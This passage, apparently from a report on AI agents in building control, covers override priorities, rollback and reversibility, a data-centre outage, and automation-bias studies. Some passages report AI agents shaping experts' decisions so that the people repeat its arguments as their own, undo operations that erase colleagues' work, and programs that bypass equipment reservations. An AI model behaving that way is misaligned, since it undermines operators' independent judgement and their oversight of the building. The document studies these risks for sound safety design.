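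The operator then holds the valve at 30 percent for an hour, and the air warms to 16 °C. Because the air is 3 degrees too warm, the controller adds 1.5 points a minute to its running total, although the valve doesn't move. After an hour at that temperature, the total has grown by 90 points to 140. Adding the 15 points from the first part of the rule gives a command of 155 percent, so the valve jumps from 30 percent to fully open when the operator releases it. It then stays open too long, because the total has to shrink before the valve can close, and the air becomes too cold.

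To avoid this, the controller can adjust its running total while the operator is in control, so that the valve position it calculates always matches the actual one. When the operator releases control, the total would be 15, since 5 × 3 + 15 = 30. The valve stays at 30 percent and begins to open at about 1.5 percentage points a minute. Control engineers call this bumpless transfer. It works only if the controller can read the valve's actual position, which is another reason for physical switches and panels to report their current state.

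Releasing many overrides at once can also cause a jump in electrical current. If overrides hold 20 fans off until 6:00, all 20 may start together. The system should release the overrides a few at a time.

### When a manual change causes the failure

Taking manual control doesn't make a building safer if the operator does the wrong thing. In November 2025 a cooling failure at a CyrusOne data centre in Aurora, Illinois, halted trading at CME, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges, for more than ten hours.

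CyrusOne first blamed a machinery failure (Fortune, 2025). It later said that staff and contractors had not followed the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather (Energy Connects, *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says*, 2025). The cooling system became overloaded and temperatures rose.

Carrier Management (2025) gives more detail from a confidential report that Bloomberg reviewed. The day before Thanksgiving, the workers switched the towers to a cold-weather mode without following the protocol. Their first attempts to fix the problem made it worse. CME said the same, and added that those attempts eventually caused several chillers to fail. As a tenant, CME had an interest in blaming the operator, but the confidential report supports its claim that the attempts made the problem worse.

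The workers in this case changed the mode by hand because the site, which was about two decades old, didn't automate some critical functions. They weren't overriding an AI, so the failure isn't evidence that operators should leave AI systems alone. It does show that a manual command can need checking as much as an automated one. For example, before accepting the cold-weather mode, software could calculate whether the towers could still remove the heat that the computers were producing. If they couldn't, it could refuse the change or ask for a second person to approve it.

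Industry executives told Bloomberg that the site lacked automation that could override human lapses. BACnet's priority order allows for such automation while keeping the principle that a person should be able to override the AI. A few simple protections can sit at slots 5 and 6, above the operator, while the AI stays below at slot 12. The operator can then change the AI's comfort and energy settings but can't accidentally restart a compressor too soon. In case a faulty sensor triggers one of these protections, a trained engineer still needs a way to bypass it, such as a switch at the machine, and a written procedure for doing so.

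The operator also needs a realistic estimate of how long recovery will take. CME had a backup site near New York but chose not to move there because the available information indicated a short outage. CyrusOne has since revised its cold-weather procedures, put more engineers on site and increased training.

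## How is an automated action reversed, and what cannot be reversed?

Taking control of a point stops the automation from doing more, but it doesn't undo what the automation has already done. Vendors often sell the remedy as "rollback", which can mean releasing a command, restoring a saved value or compensating for an effect with a new action.

### Release, restore or compensate

Suppose the office's AI raised the supply-air setpoint from 13 to 15 °C at 9:00. At 19:00 the operator notices that the floor is damp and wants to reverse the change. By then, the scheduled setpoint has changed to its evening value of 14 °C.

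| Operation | What the operator does | Setpoint afterwards | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Clears the AI's command | 14 °C, from the schedule | A priority slot that only the AI uses |
| Restore | Writes the saved value back | 13 °C, the morning's value | A copy of the old value and permission to write it |
| Compensate | Acts against the effect | 12 °C for an hour, to dry the air | Knowing what the effect was |

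Release is usually the best choice where the point has priority slots, because it brings in the value that suits the current time and works even if nobody kept a record. Restoring brings back the morning's value, which may no longer be suitable. Neither dries air that is already damp, so the operator may also need to compensate.

### Schedules and tuning values need a saved copy

BACnet groups related values into objects, and only some kinds of object have priority slots. Siemens lists six kinds in its own platform: the analogue, binary and multi-state versions of outputs and values. Schedules and control loops are not on the list. If an agent rewrites one of those, the operator cannot restore an older command by releasing the agent's.

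A schedule is harder to save than a setpoint because the controller normally calculates its current value from other settings. ASHRAE (2024), in an addendum to the BACnet standard, describes these as a weekly timetable, a timetable of exceptions, and a default for times that neither covers. Suppose an agent shortens Friday's hours and deletes a public holiday. If the software saved only the current value, such as "occupied" at 9:00 on Tuesday, the operator couldn't use it to find Friday's original hours or the deleted holiday. The software has to copy both timetables and the default before it changes anything. One of the standard's scheduling profiles requires room for at least six entries a day, or 42 a week, so a timetable can hold too many entries for an operator to remember reliably.

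Tuning values have a similar problem. The office's cooling valve follows a rule that multiplies the temperature error by 5. If an agent changes the 5 to 10 to get a faster response, the valve may start swinging back and forth. Chipkin's *What the Loop Object Is*, a guide from a supplier of building-network software, explains that a technician can read and rewrite tuning values over the network. The values have no fixed units because each manufacturer chooses its own formula, so restoring them requires a copy saved from the same controller.

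OPC Foundation's *7.18 BACnetLoopType* lists three tuning constants and one priority number among the loop's properties. The priority number applies to the loop's commands to the valve, so if an operator overrides the valve and later releases it, the 10 will still be in place and the valve will swing again. The operator has to restore the 5, along with the original value of any other constant the agent changed, because the constants work as a set.

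### What the log has to hold

An operator can restore a value only if something recorded it. For the supply-air change, a useful log entry would look like this:

| Entry | Example | What the operator uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Old value | 13 °C, from the schedule | Restoring the setpoint |
| New value | 15 °C, read back after writing | Checking whether anyone has changed it since |
| Source | AI agent, approved by the day operator | Knowing whom to ask |
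| Time | 9:00 | Working out which hours and rooms the change affected |
| Reason | Several boxes were reheating cooled air | Judging whether the old problem will return |

In an official interpretation of the BACnet standard, ASHRAE (2024) explains that a point with priority slots can show the source of the command in force, or "None" if the default applies. The source is a device, an object in a device or a network address, so commands from two people who share a workstation may look identical.

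The last-command time can mislead after a command is released. Under a correction that ASHRAE (2020) published, it is the time of the release, not of the older command that takes over. Suppose the schedule writes 13 °C at 7:00, the AI writes 15 °C at 9:00, and the operator clears the AI's command at 14:00. The controller then shows the schedule as the source and 14:00 as the time, as if the schedule had just written 13 °C. A separate list holds a time for each slot and still shows 7:00 for the schedule.

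Only points with priority slots keep these times, so schedules and tuning values, which most need a record, don't have them. The value-source feature also doesn't record the old value or the reason for the change. The agent's software should save both before it writes a new value, because nobody will reliably reconstruct them a week later.

According to Chipkin's *What the Audit Log Object Is*, BACnet's audit log merges the records of an operation from the device that sent the command and the device that received it, and adds a time. When the log is full, new records overwrite the oldest. An agent that changes 50 points every five minutes produces 14,400 records a day, so a log with room for 10,000 would start overwriting its oldest records after about 17 hours. Building operators need to copy them elsewhere before then.

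Siemens' *Device Audit Logs* says that a device must support audit logging and have enough storage, and that someone must set up the collection by hand. The owner also chooses which objects and operations to record, and could easily include setpoints but forget schedules.

### Reservations and reverts in VOLTTRON

VOLTTRON, an open-source platform for running control programs in buildings, has undo commands built in. It calls every such program an "agent", whether or not the program uses AI. According to VOLTTRON's *Actuator Agent*, a program that wants to control equipment goes through four steps:

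1. It reserves one or more devices for a set time.
2. It waits for that time to start.
3. It writes its values.
4. It cancels the reservation when it has finished.

Each reservation has one of three priorities:

| Priority | Can it displace another reservation? | Can another reservation displace it? |
|---|---|---|
| HIGH | Yes, unless the other is HIGH or a LOW one that has started | Never |
| LOW | No | Only before it starts |
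| LOW_PREEMPT | No | At any time |

Suppose the office's AI holds the air handler at LOW_PREEMPT from 14:00 to 16:00 and has written a value of 15 °C to it. At 15:00 a maintenance program makes a HIGH reservation for the air handler. VOLTTRON notifies the AI, which must do its own cleanup within a grace period, 60 seconds by default. If the AI misses the notice, the 15 °C value can stay in force, and any later attempt by the AI to revert it fails with an error for as long as the maintenance program holds the air handler.

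No other program can interrupt a HIGH priority reservation once VOLTTRON has granted it, including a program that acts for the operator. The owner should therefore keep AI agents at LOW_PREEMPT priority, and the operator needs an override at the controller that doesn't depend on VOLTTRON.

Reservations also protect a device only from programs that respect them. By default, VOLTTRON accepts a write without a reservation unless someone else has reserved the device. VOLTTRON's *actuator.agent module*, a reference page for programmers, says that such a write causes an error, but it also lists the setting that allows these writes as on by default. An owner should turn the setting off and then try an unreserved write to check whether VOLTTRON rejects it. A program may also be able to bypass reservations by sending commands directly to the driver, the software that translates them for a particular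 kind of equipment.

Two "revert" commands undo changes. One resets a single point and the other resets every writable point on a device. Both return points to "default or prior values", and the driver determines which. For the supply-air setpoint, one driver might release the AI's command so that the schedule's 13 °C takes over. Another might write a fixed default of 12 °C. A third might write 14 °C, the value in place when the driver started up last week. An operator who presses "revert" and expects this morning's setpoint could get any of these.

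The installer can check in an afternoon how each kind of point reverts by writing a test value, reverting it and recording the resulting value. Reverting a whole device needs more caution, because it also resets values that other people and programs have changed.

VOLTTRON can trigger one kind of reversal without a command. Like the software that Pritoni and colleagues tested, it can send equipment a heartbeat. VOLTTRON's heartbeat is a point that alternates between 1 and 0, every 60 seconds by default. Someone has to program each controller to resume its own control when the alternation stops. Because the heartbeat comes from the platform and not from the AI, it continues if the AI crashes while VOLTTRON keeps running. The AI's last setpoint then stays in place unless it has an end time.

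### A chain of steps with a way back

Some automated actions have several steps, and reversing one may not be enough. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced the saga in 1987 to handle this in databases. A saga is a series of steps that each have a compensating step. If one step fails, the software runs the compensating steps for all the completed steps, starting with the most recent.

Suppose the electricity supplier asks the office building to use less power from 14:00 to 17:00 on a hot day. In a draft addendum to BACnet, ASHRAE (2024) gives an example of how a building might respond, by raising office setpoints and switching off low-priority loads. The agent adds some cooling beforehand and a message to the tenants:

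| Step | Action | Compensating step | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pre-cool, 12:00 | Lower room setpoints from 24 to 22 °C for two hours | Restore 24 °C | The electricity already used |
| 2. Shed load, 14:00 | Raise setpoints to 26 °C and switch off the car chargers | Restore 24 °C and restart the chargers a few at a time | Warmer rooms, and cars with less charge |
| 3. Notify tenants, 14:05 | Send a message about the warm afternoon | Send a correction | People have read the first message |

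Suppose the mail server fails and the email in step 3 isn't delivered. A strict saga would restart the chargers and put the setpoints back to 24 °C, but it would have nothing to restore for step 1 because the pre-cooling ended at 14:00. The building would have used electricity for cooling it didn't need and given the supplier no reduction. It would be more sensible to retry the email for ten minutes and then ask the operator, who can put a notice in the lobby. Full reversal suits failures that make the rest of the plan unsafe, for example if step 2 had switched off a laboratory's extraction fans.

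A failed step may also have partly worked. For example, the message service might stop responding after reaching half the tenants. If the software then reverses the plan, those tenants will dress for a warmer afternoon than they get. The software should therefore check what was delivered before it repeats or reverses anything.

Irreversible steps should come as late as possible, so that if an earlier step fails, the software stops before reaching them. An email to tenants cannot be taken back, but tenants want to know before the rooms get warm. The agent could test the mail server at noon, before it starts cooling, and send the message shortly before 14:00.

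When a request made through BACnet's built-in load-shedding feature finishes, ASHRAE requires the requested level to return to a default, not to an earlier request that the agent replaced. The saga therefore has to save the earlier request if the building still needs it.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) proposes a rule for software agents that receive new instructions partway through a task. The agent finds the earliest step that conflicts with the new instructions and that it can't exactly undo, goes back to just before that step and continues from there. In 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3 on simulated tasks such as planning an event, this rule gave results about as good as starting over, which wasted 14.6 times as many steps.

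If the supplier ends the event at 16:00 instead of 17:00, the office's agent could leave the pre-cooling alone and correct only the later steps. The rule works less well when actions run at the same time, because it undoes every change after the conflict. It would also reverse an unrelated lighting change that the agent made at 14:10.

### What if someone has changed the same point since?

Suppose step 2 raises the lobby's setpoint from 24 to 26 °C at 14:00. At 14:20, another agent that manages visitors' comfort lowers it to 25 °C. The plan fails at 14:30, and the saga restores the saved value of 24 °C. This reverses the mistake but also overwrites the other agent's change.

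Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested this kind of collision with files and databases, not buildings. An AI agent's edit to a file was followed by somebody else's edit, either in a different paragraph or on the same line, and they tried each case with four text formats. Three ways of undoing the agent's edit gave different results:

| Method | Later edit in another paragraph | Later edit on the same line |
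|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole saved copy | Erased the later work | Erased the later work |
| Restore only if nothing has changed since | Stopped and left the file alone | Stopped and left the file alone |
| Merge the two sets of changes | Removed the agent's edit and kept the later one | Stopped and left the file alone |

The results were the same in all four formats. In a database, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that somebody had added later. Because the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent started, a check that only compares the system with its earlier state would have counted this as a success.

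In their test of Git, a program that tracks versions of files, the undo command reversed the most recent change. When a colleague had made a change after the agent, the command removed the colleague's change from the current version and left the agent's in. An "undo last change" button on a building's control screen would have the same fault, so the button should refer to a particular entry in the log.

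For the lobby, the software should restore 24 °C only if the setpoint is still the 26 °C that the agent wrote. That check can fail if someone deliberately chose 26 °C at 14:20. The software could catch this by also comparing the source and time of the last command. The simplest protection is to give each agent its own priority slot, so that releasing one command can't change another.

Waghmare and Sufi made the changes one after another, so they didn't test what happens if somebody writes a new value between the check and the restoration. To prevent such a write, the software could reserve the air handler, as VOLTTRON does, then check the current value, restore the earlier one and cancel the reservation. This works only if every program has to reserve the air handler before writing to it.

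When the check fails, a person has to choose between the two values. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes *TaskVM*, a prototype for agents that operate ordinary computer programs, which marks such conflicts on the screen. Before a rollback, it shows which steps it would restore and flags effects it can't automatically compensate for. That preview would be useful in a control room.

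In a study of 37 people by Yang and colleagues, participants felt more in control of recovery, and trusted the agent more, with an undo screen than with a chat interface. Both interfaces replayed the same agent behaviour, so the extra trust came from the display and not from better results. A good undo screen can therefore raise operators' trust in an agent that makes as many mistakes as before.

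### Sorting actions by how well they can be undone

A building's owner would ideally know before an action how hard it will be to reverse. Waghmare and Sufi sort agents' actions into five classes, each with a suggested rule. The building examples here are additions:

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule | Building example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act | Read a temperature |
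| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved state that no outsider has seen or acted on | Act, then notify | Edit a draft schedule that isn't in use |
| R2, compensable | A known action with a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Book a contractor who charges a fixed cancellation fee |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask each time | Change the supply-air setpoint |
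| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or make up for it | Never act alone | Send a tenant's door code to the wrong person |

The old state can be restored exactly only if the software recorded it in full, the agent can write it back without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. This last condition is often not met in buildings. By the time the operator restores 13 °C, someone in the damp meeting room may have opened a window or gone home.

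The supply-air setpoint is in R3 because that class includes all changes to physical state, access and availability. Taken literally, the rule would require approval for every 0.1 °C step of a standard control sequence, which no operator could manage. Waghmare and Sufi allow an owner to lower a class for a documented reason, and they stress that reversibility is separate from severity. A small temperature change is hard to reverse exactly but hardly matters, so preset limits can handle it. The classes are more useful for finding actions that look minor but have permanent effects.

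Researchers don't yet agree on how to classify some actions. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended message to outsiders in R4, because nobody can make the reader forget it. The first view is more practical for a message about a warm afternoon, but the second is right when the message contains a door code.

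Waghmare and Sufi also wrote a program that assigns the classes automatically, and drafted labels for 536 tools that agents use to operate other software. The program passed all 738 checks of its rules, though the expected answers came from those same rules. When one author reviewed a sample with AI help, 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft labels, and 67 of the other 73 put the action in a more severe class. The review suggests that the draft labels may make actions look easier to undo than they are, though it was not independent.

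The classes also did not reduce the number of approvals. In 1,209 recorded runs without an attack, the program would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 under a simple rule based on whether an action reads or writes. In the 29 attacks that could be traced to a harmful action, the program stopped that action every time, while the simple rule stopped it in 18. The entire difference came from treating web pages as a possible route for leaking data, which has little to do with heating and cooling.

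The program doesn't make backups or carry out the recovery. It assumes that each command works as intended, but in a building, a valve may stick after the operator restores the setpoint. None of the tests involved physical equipment, and none measured whether the classes reduce harm in real use.

### The agent remembers the mistake

Restoring the building's previous settings doesn't remove the notes the AI agent has saved. For example, the AI might have saved a note that 15 °C works well on mild mornings. If the operator puts the setpoint back to 13 °C, the AI will still read that note on the next mild morning and propose 15 °C again.

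Zhai and colleagues treat this as the easy part, because software can always cut an agent's working text back to an earlier point. That is true of an agent that forgets everything between tasks. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, describes how a deleted record can survive in summaries and other material the agent derived from it. The office's operator would have to delete the note and everything derived from it, including any training data from the damp day.

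Few systems can reverse decisions that were affected by stored information. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, 269 deal with retrieving stored information and only 27 provide any kind of rollback for such decisions. None of the 435 reports how often recovery worked, or what it cost, after the stored information had been corrupted. Ding and colleagues searched specifically for rollback, so they probably didn't miss it by looking in the wrong place, although they describe their counts as estimates and not a census. Buyers therefore have good reason to ask for a demonstration when a product page advertises rollback.

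### Why the room lags behind the command

Even a perfect reversal of the command leaves the building where the mistake took it. Suppose the AI switched off a room's cooling on a hot day and the room warmed from 22 to 27 °C. The operator restores the cooling at 14:00. If the cooling and the weather then stay steady, the room's temperature follows

**T(t) = T_end + (T_0 − T_end) · e^(−t/τ)**

Here T_0 is the temperature at the moment of reversal, 27 °C, and T_end is the temperature the room is heading for, 22 °C. The time constant τ (tau) describes how slowly the room responds. It depends on how much heat the walls and furniture hold and how easily that heat escapes. After one time constant, about 37 percent of the original gap is left. With τ = 4 hours:

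| Hours after the reversal | Room temperature |
|---|---|
| 0 | 27.0 °C |
| 1 | 25.9 °C |
| 2 | 25.0 °C |
| 4 | 23.8 °C |
| 6 | 23.1 °C |
| 9.2 | 22.5 °C |

The room comes within 0.5 °C of normal when 5 · e^(−t/4) = 0.5, which gives t = 4 · ln(10), or about 9.2 hours. Although the operator reversed the command immediately, the room is not comfortable again until about 23:12, after everyone has gone home. A screen that shows "change reversed" at 14:00 is accurate only for the setpoint, so it should also give the room's expected recovery time.

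If the equipment has spare capacity, the operator can speed this up by running it hard enough to eventually bring the room to 17 °C, then returning to normal cooling when the room reaches 22.5 °C. This takes about 2.4 hours instead of 9.2. An ordinary room thermostat does something similar automatically if the air handler can deliver enough cold air.

Noticing the mistake early also shortens recovery. Suppose the room was heading for 32 °C with the cooling off and would take about 2.8 hours to reach 27 °C. If the operator had restored the cooling after half an hour, the room would have reached only 23.2 °C and recovered in about 3.4 hours, even without extra cooling.

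The same slowness makes pre-cooling worthwhile. If the rooms in the load-shedding plan would eventually warm to 30 °C without cooling, they take about 2.8 hours to reach 26 °C when pre-cooled to 22 °C, compared with about 1.6 hours from the usual 24 °C.

### Effects with no undo

A room that got too warm will cool down again, but this won't repair equipment that broke or restore goods that spoiled in the meantime.

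Suppose an agent fully opens the outdoor-air damper when it is −10 °C outside and the heating valve is shut. Water standing in the coil can freeze, expand by about 9 percent and split the tubes. The operator can close the damper in a minute or so, but only a repair will fix the coil. The damage may not show until the ice melts and the coil leaks into the ceiling.

**Spoiled medicines.** Many vaccines have to stay between 2 and 8 °C. Suppose an agent mistakes a pharmacy's cold room for an ordinary store and turns off its cooling. The air warms from 5 °C towards 21 °C, again with a time constant of 4 hours, and passes 8 °C after about 50 minutes. The operator has to reverse the command before then, so an alarm that waits two hours, as one of the office's humidity alarms does, would come too late. Turning the cooling back on will return the room to 5 °C but won't reverse any damage to the vaccines,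 and the vials will probably look the same as before. A pharmacist has to set them aside and use the temperature log to work out which ones are still safe.

The owner can use the same calculation to sort physical actions. The operator may be able to rely on reversal if someone can notice and respond before the harm becomes permanent. Otherwise, the action needs approval beforehand or a limit that blocks it.

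If an automated system opens a server room door to an intruder, the operator may have only seconds to respond. The operator can relock the door, but then has to find out who came in and what they touched. The owner can replace stolen equipment and change passwords, but can't make a client list private again if the intruder photographed it.

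## Do people notice when an automated recommendation is wrong?

An operator can't refuse, override or reverse a bad action without noticing that it is bad. In experiments, people often follow wrong advice that they could have checked, and overlook problems that the software hasn't flagged. They also reject good advice, a mistake that gets less attention but can be more common. Most of this evidence comes from aviation and medicine, so applying it to buildings takes some interpretation.

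### Following bad advice and trusting silence

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on five studies, defines a commission error as following an automated instruction without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the software didn't detect it.

A commission error could occur at the office's approval gate. The AI proposes raising the supply air temperature from 13 to 15 °C because several boxes are reheating cooled air. The same screen shows an outdoor dew point of 16 °C, which means the outdoor air is too humid for that setpoint. The operator reads the AI's reason, finds it sensible and approves the change.

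As an example of an omission error, suppose the sensor in a pharmacy's cold room sticks at 5 °C while the room warms to 10 °C. The fault-detection software reads the stuck value and raises no alarm. A thermometer on the door shows the real temperature, but the operator walks past it twice that morning without looking because they now rely on the software to monitor the room.

An approval gate does not protect against the second error, because the operator receives no request about the cold room to approve or refuse.

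### Eighty students and an imperfect assistant

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both errors in a classic study published in 1999, and Skitka's NASA report describes the experiment in detail. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to stay on a moving target, pressed a button at each waypoint on a map and watched gauges for readings in the red. Half of the students also had a monitoring aid, which announced events and gave instructions for responding to them.

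Across 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction at another six. The experimenters warned the students that it could fail in both ways, and told them that the gauges and the map were always right. Anyone who kept looking at the instruments could have avoided every error.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the six when the aid was silent | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
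| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 (65%) | None given |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Only one student with the aid never followed a wrong instruction, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

The students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81 percent of events when it announced 94 percent. Telling operators that an AI makes mistakes is unlikely to be enough to make them check, since these students knew the aid made mistakes and still didn't check.

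Even so, the students with the aid did better overall. They responded correctly to about 11 more of the 88 ordinary events and about 6 fewer of the other 12. But some events in a building matter much more than others, so a higher total might not make such an aid worth having there. One missed failure in a cold room could cost more than a hundred well-chosen setpoints save.

The joystick probably made things worse, because it needed constant attention. Parasuraman and Manzey's review of earlier experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that people neglect to monitor automation when manual tasks compete for their attention.

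### How many of the mistakes does the advice cause?

People also make mistakes without software, so counting how often they agree with wrong advice overstates the harm the advice does. A fair test compares them with a second group who face the same cases without the advice.

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, screened 13,821 papers from several fields and kept 74. Most of the research showed that people performed better overall with decision software. Goddard's doctoral thesis also pools four healthcare studies that had a proper comparison group. Three tested whether people reading an electrocardiogram, a trace of the heart's electrical activity, repeated a computer's misreading of it. The fourth tested whether nurses spotted medication errors.

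People made the mistake on 231 of 427 occasions (54 percent) with the wrong advice and on 172 of 407 (42 percent) without it. The advice therefore added about 12 mistakes per hundred cases to the roughly 42 that would have happened anyway. In the pooled analysis, wrong advice raised the risk by 26 percent (95 percent confidence interval 11 to 44 percent).

The same may be true in a building, particularly when the AI's error comes from a false sensor reading. An operator who relies on that sensor could have chosen the same bad setpoint without the AI.

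Another way to isolate the effect is to record people's answers before and after they see the advice, and count how often they switch from a right answer to a wrong one. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 pathology experts made this switch in about 7 percent of cases, although AI improved their performance overall. Time pressure didn't make these switches more common, but there may have been too few to detect a difference. Time pressure did seem to pull the experts' answers closer to the AI's when the AI was wrong.

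Accepting a recommendation is also less work than changing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if the correction took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. Most approval screens have this imbalance. Accepting a recommended 15 °C takes one click, while changing it to 14 °C means working out how that would affect the airflow.

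### Do training and experience protect?

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that people don't notice. Both experts and novices showed automation bias, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. But Goddard and colleagues list training among the things that reduce the bias. They can both be right if training and experience reduce errors but many remain. A more recent experiment with radiologists shows that pattern for experience.

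*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
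|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced readers resisted bad advice more than twice as often as the beginners, but it still misled them more than half the time. These figures compare how readers did with right and wrong advice, so they don't show how the same readers would have done with no advice.

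Pilots have similar trouble. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) reports a study in which airline pilots chose where to divert. In one scenario the tempting choice was Hanover, which was already running out of capacity. Six of the eight pilots who had an AI recommendation chose Hanover without considering the traffic, compared with one of the eight without AI. The groups were small, but a gap this wide in the expected direction would arise by chance only about 2 percent of the time. A building operator could make the same mistake by approving warmer supply air on the day of a conference that isn't in the AI's data.

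According to Goddard's thesis, participants in an older flight study by Mosier and colleagues missed 55 percent of the events that the automation failed to report. The thesis puts their commission error rate at 0 percent, but Parasuraman and Manzey put it at 100 percent, so this section relies on neither figure.

All of these experiments predate the newest language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. It tested 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the doctors got the recommendations unchanged, while the other half got versions in which the researchers had planted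 errors in three of the six cases.

Doctors given the flawed recommendations scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 84.9 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half of the cases contained errors, so if both groups did equally well on the rest, the gap on the cases with errors could have been about 28 points.

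The trial had no group working without AI, so some of that gap may reflect the loss of good advice rather than the influence of bad advice. It also had no untrained doctors for comparison, so although 20 hours of training was not enough to prevent the harm, it may have reduced it.

Using a newer model doesn't make people more alert to its errors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six cases. Those who also saw information about the model's accuracy scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations, so doctors without that information still had room to improve.

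Explanations may not help people notice errors either. *AI Consilium* (2026), a study of AI second opinions in medicine, cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the effect. The "reason" line on an approval request is still useful to an operator who checks it, but a wrong setpoint can come with a plausible reason.

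### When the software also chooses the action

When the software fails, it seems to matter whether it only shows which boxes are reheating, leaving the operator to choose a setpoint, or already proposes one, such as 15 °C.

Eighteen experiments between 1990 and 2013 compared different degrees of automation on the same task. On average, more automation was associated with better performance while the automation worked (a rank correlation of 0.51 on a scale from −1 to 1) and worse performance when it broke down and people had to take over (−0.34). Human-factors researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall.

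Performance after a breakdown suffered most in experiments where the automation went from analysing the situation to choosing an action, with a correlation of −0.90. That figure appears to rest on only two experiments, so it is better evidence that performance falls than of how much it falls.

A total breakdown is also easier to notice than a plausible but wrong setpoint. These results are therefore better evidence of how well people take over when automation fails than of how well they catch its errors. An operator who has approved an AI's setpoints for years may struggle to choose one when the AI goes offline.

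Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces. They argue that large technological systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can deduce from them. They would rather derive principles from observing real work. Their objection has some merit, since students were the participants in 14 of the 18 experiments. But an owner who has to design an approval screen this year still has no better estimate to use.

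### Advice with no right answer

Many building decisions have no single right answer. On a mild morning, 14 °C and 15 °C may both be defensible, one favouring comfort and the other energy savings. If the operator always accepts the AI's recommendations, the AI sets the building's balance between comfort and energy use, even if it never makes a mistake.

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this kind of deference in a randomised trial with 50 professional analysts. Each analyst worked with an AI agent to analyse a dataset and recommend whether to continue a policy. At four points there were two defensible options, and a coin flip decided which one the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for it. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) identifies the agent as Claude Code, the company's own product.

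The analysts went with the agent's preference 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips alone predicted 82 percent of the analysts' final recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 percent of the time.

Afterwards, more than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent.

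None of these choices was an error, because both options were reasonable each time. But they weaken the common assumption that approval logs record a person's independent judgement. When an entry reads "approved by the day operator" and gives a sensible reason, both the approval and the reason may reflect the AI's judgement.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. With the advice available, hardly anyone declined. People were right about a third as often as they were without it, but nearly twice as confident. Rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones restored only some of their caution.

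These results suggest that an operator with an AI's diagnosis on the screen will be slower to say "I'm not sure, send someone to look at the valve", which is often the best answer available in a building. They don't show the effect of AI in ordinary use, because the advice was always wrong.

### Refusing good advice

In forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, most people who couldn't adjust a model's forecasts preferred to use their own, which were worse. Professionals working with current AI can also fail to use good advice.

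Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some physicians access to GPT-4 and left others with their usual resources. According to *AI Consilium*, access made no statistically significant difference to the quality of the physicians' reasoning, even though GPT-4 performed strongly on its own. The physicians evidently left much of its ability unused, perhaps because some rejected correct diagnoses and others never asked the question that would have produced one.

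This fits the main finding of a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, who pooled experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. They tended to do well together where the people were better than the AI, and badly where the AI was better.

Later medical trials are somewhat more encouraging. In a second trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks than those without it, though they took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors improved whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. *AI Consilium* reports that neither trial showed that doctors working with the AI did reliably better than the AI alone. Adding a person to a strong AI therefore doesn't necessarily improve its answers.

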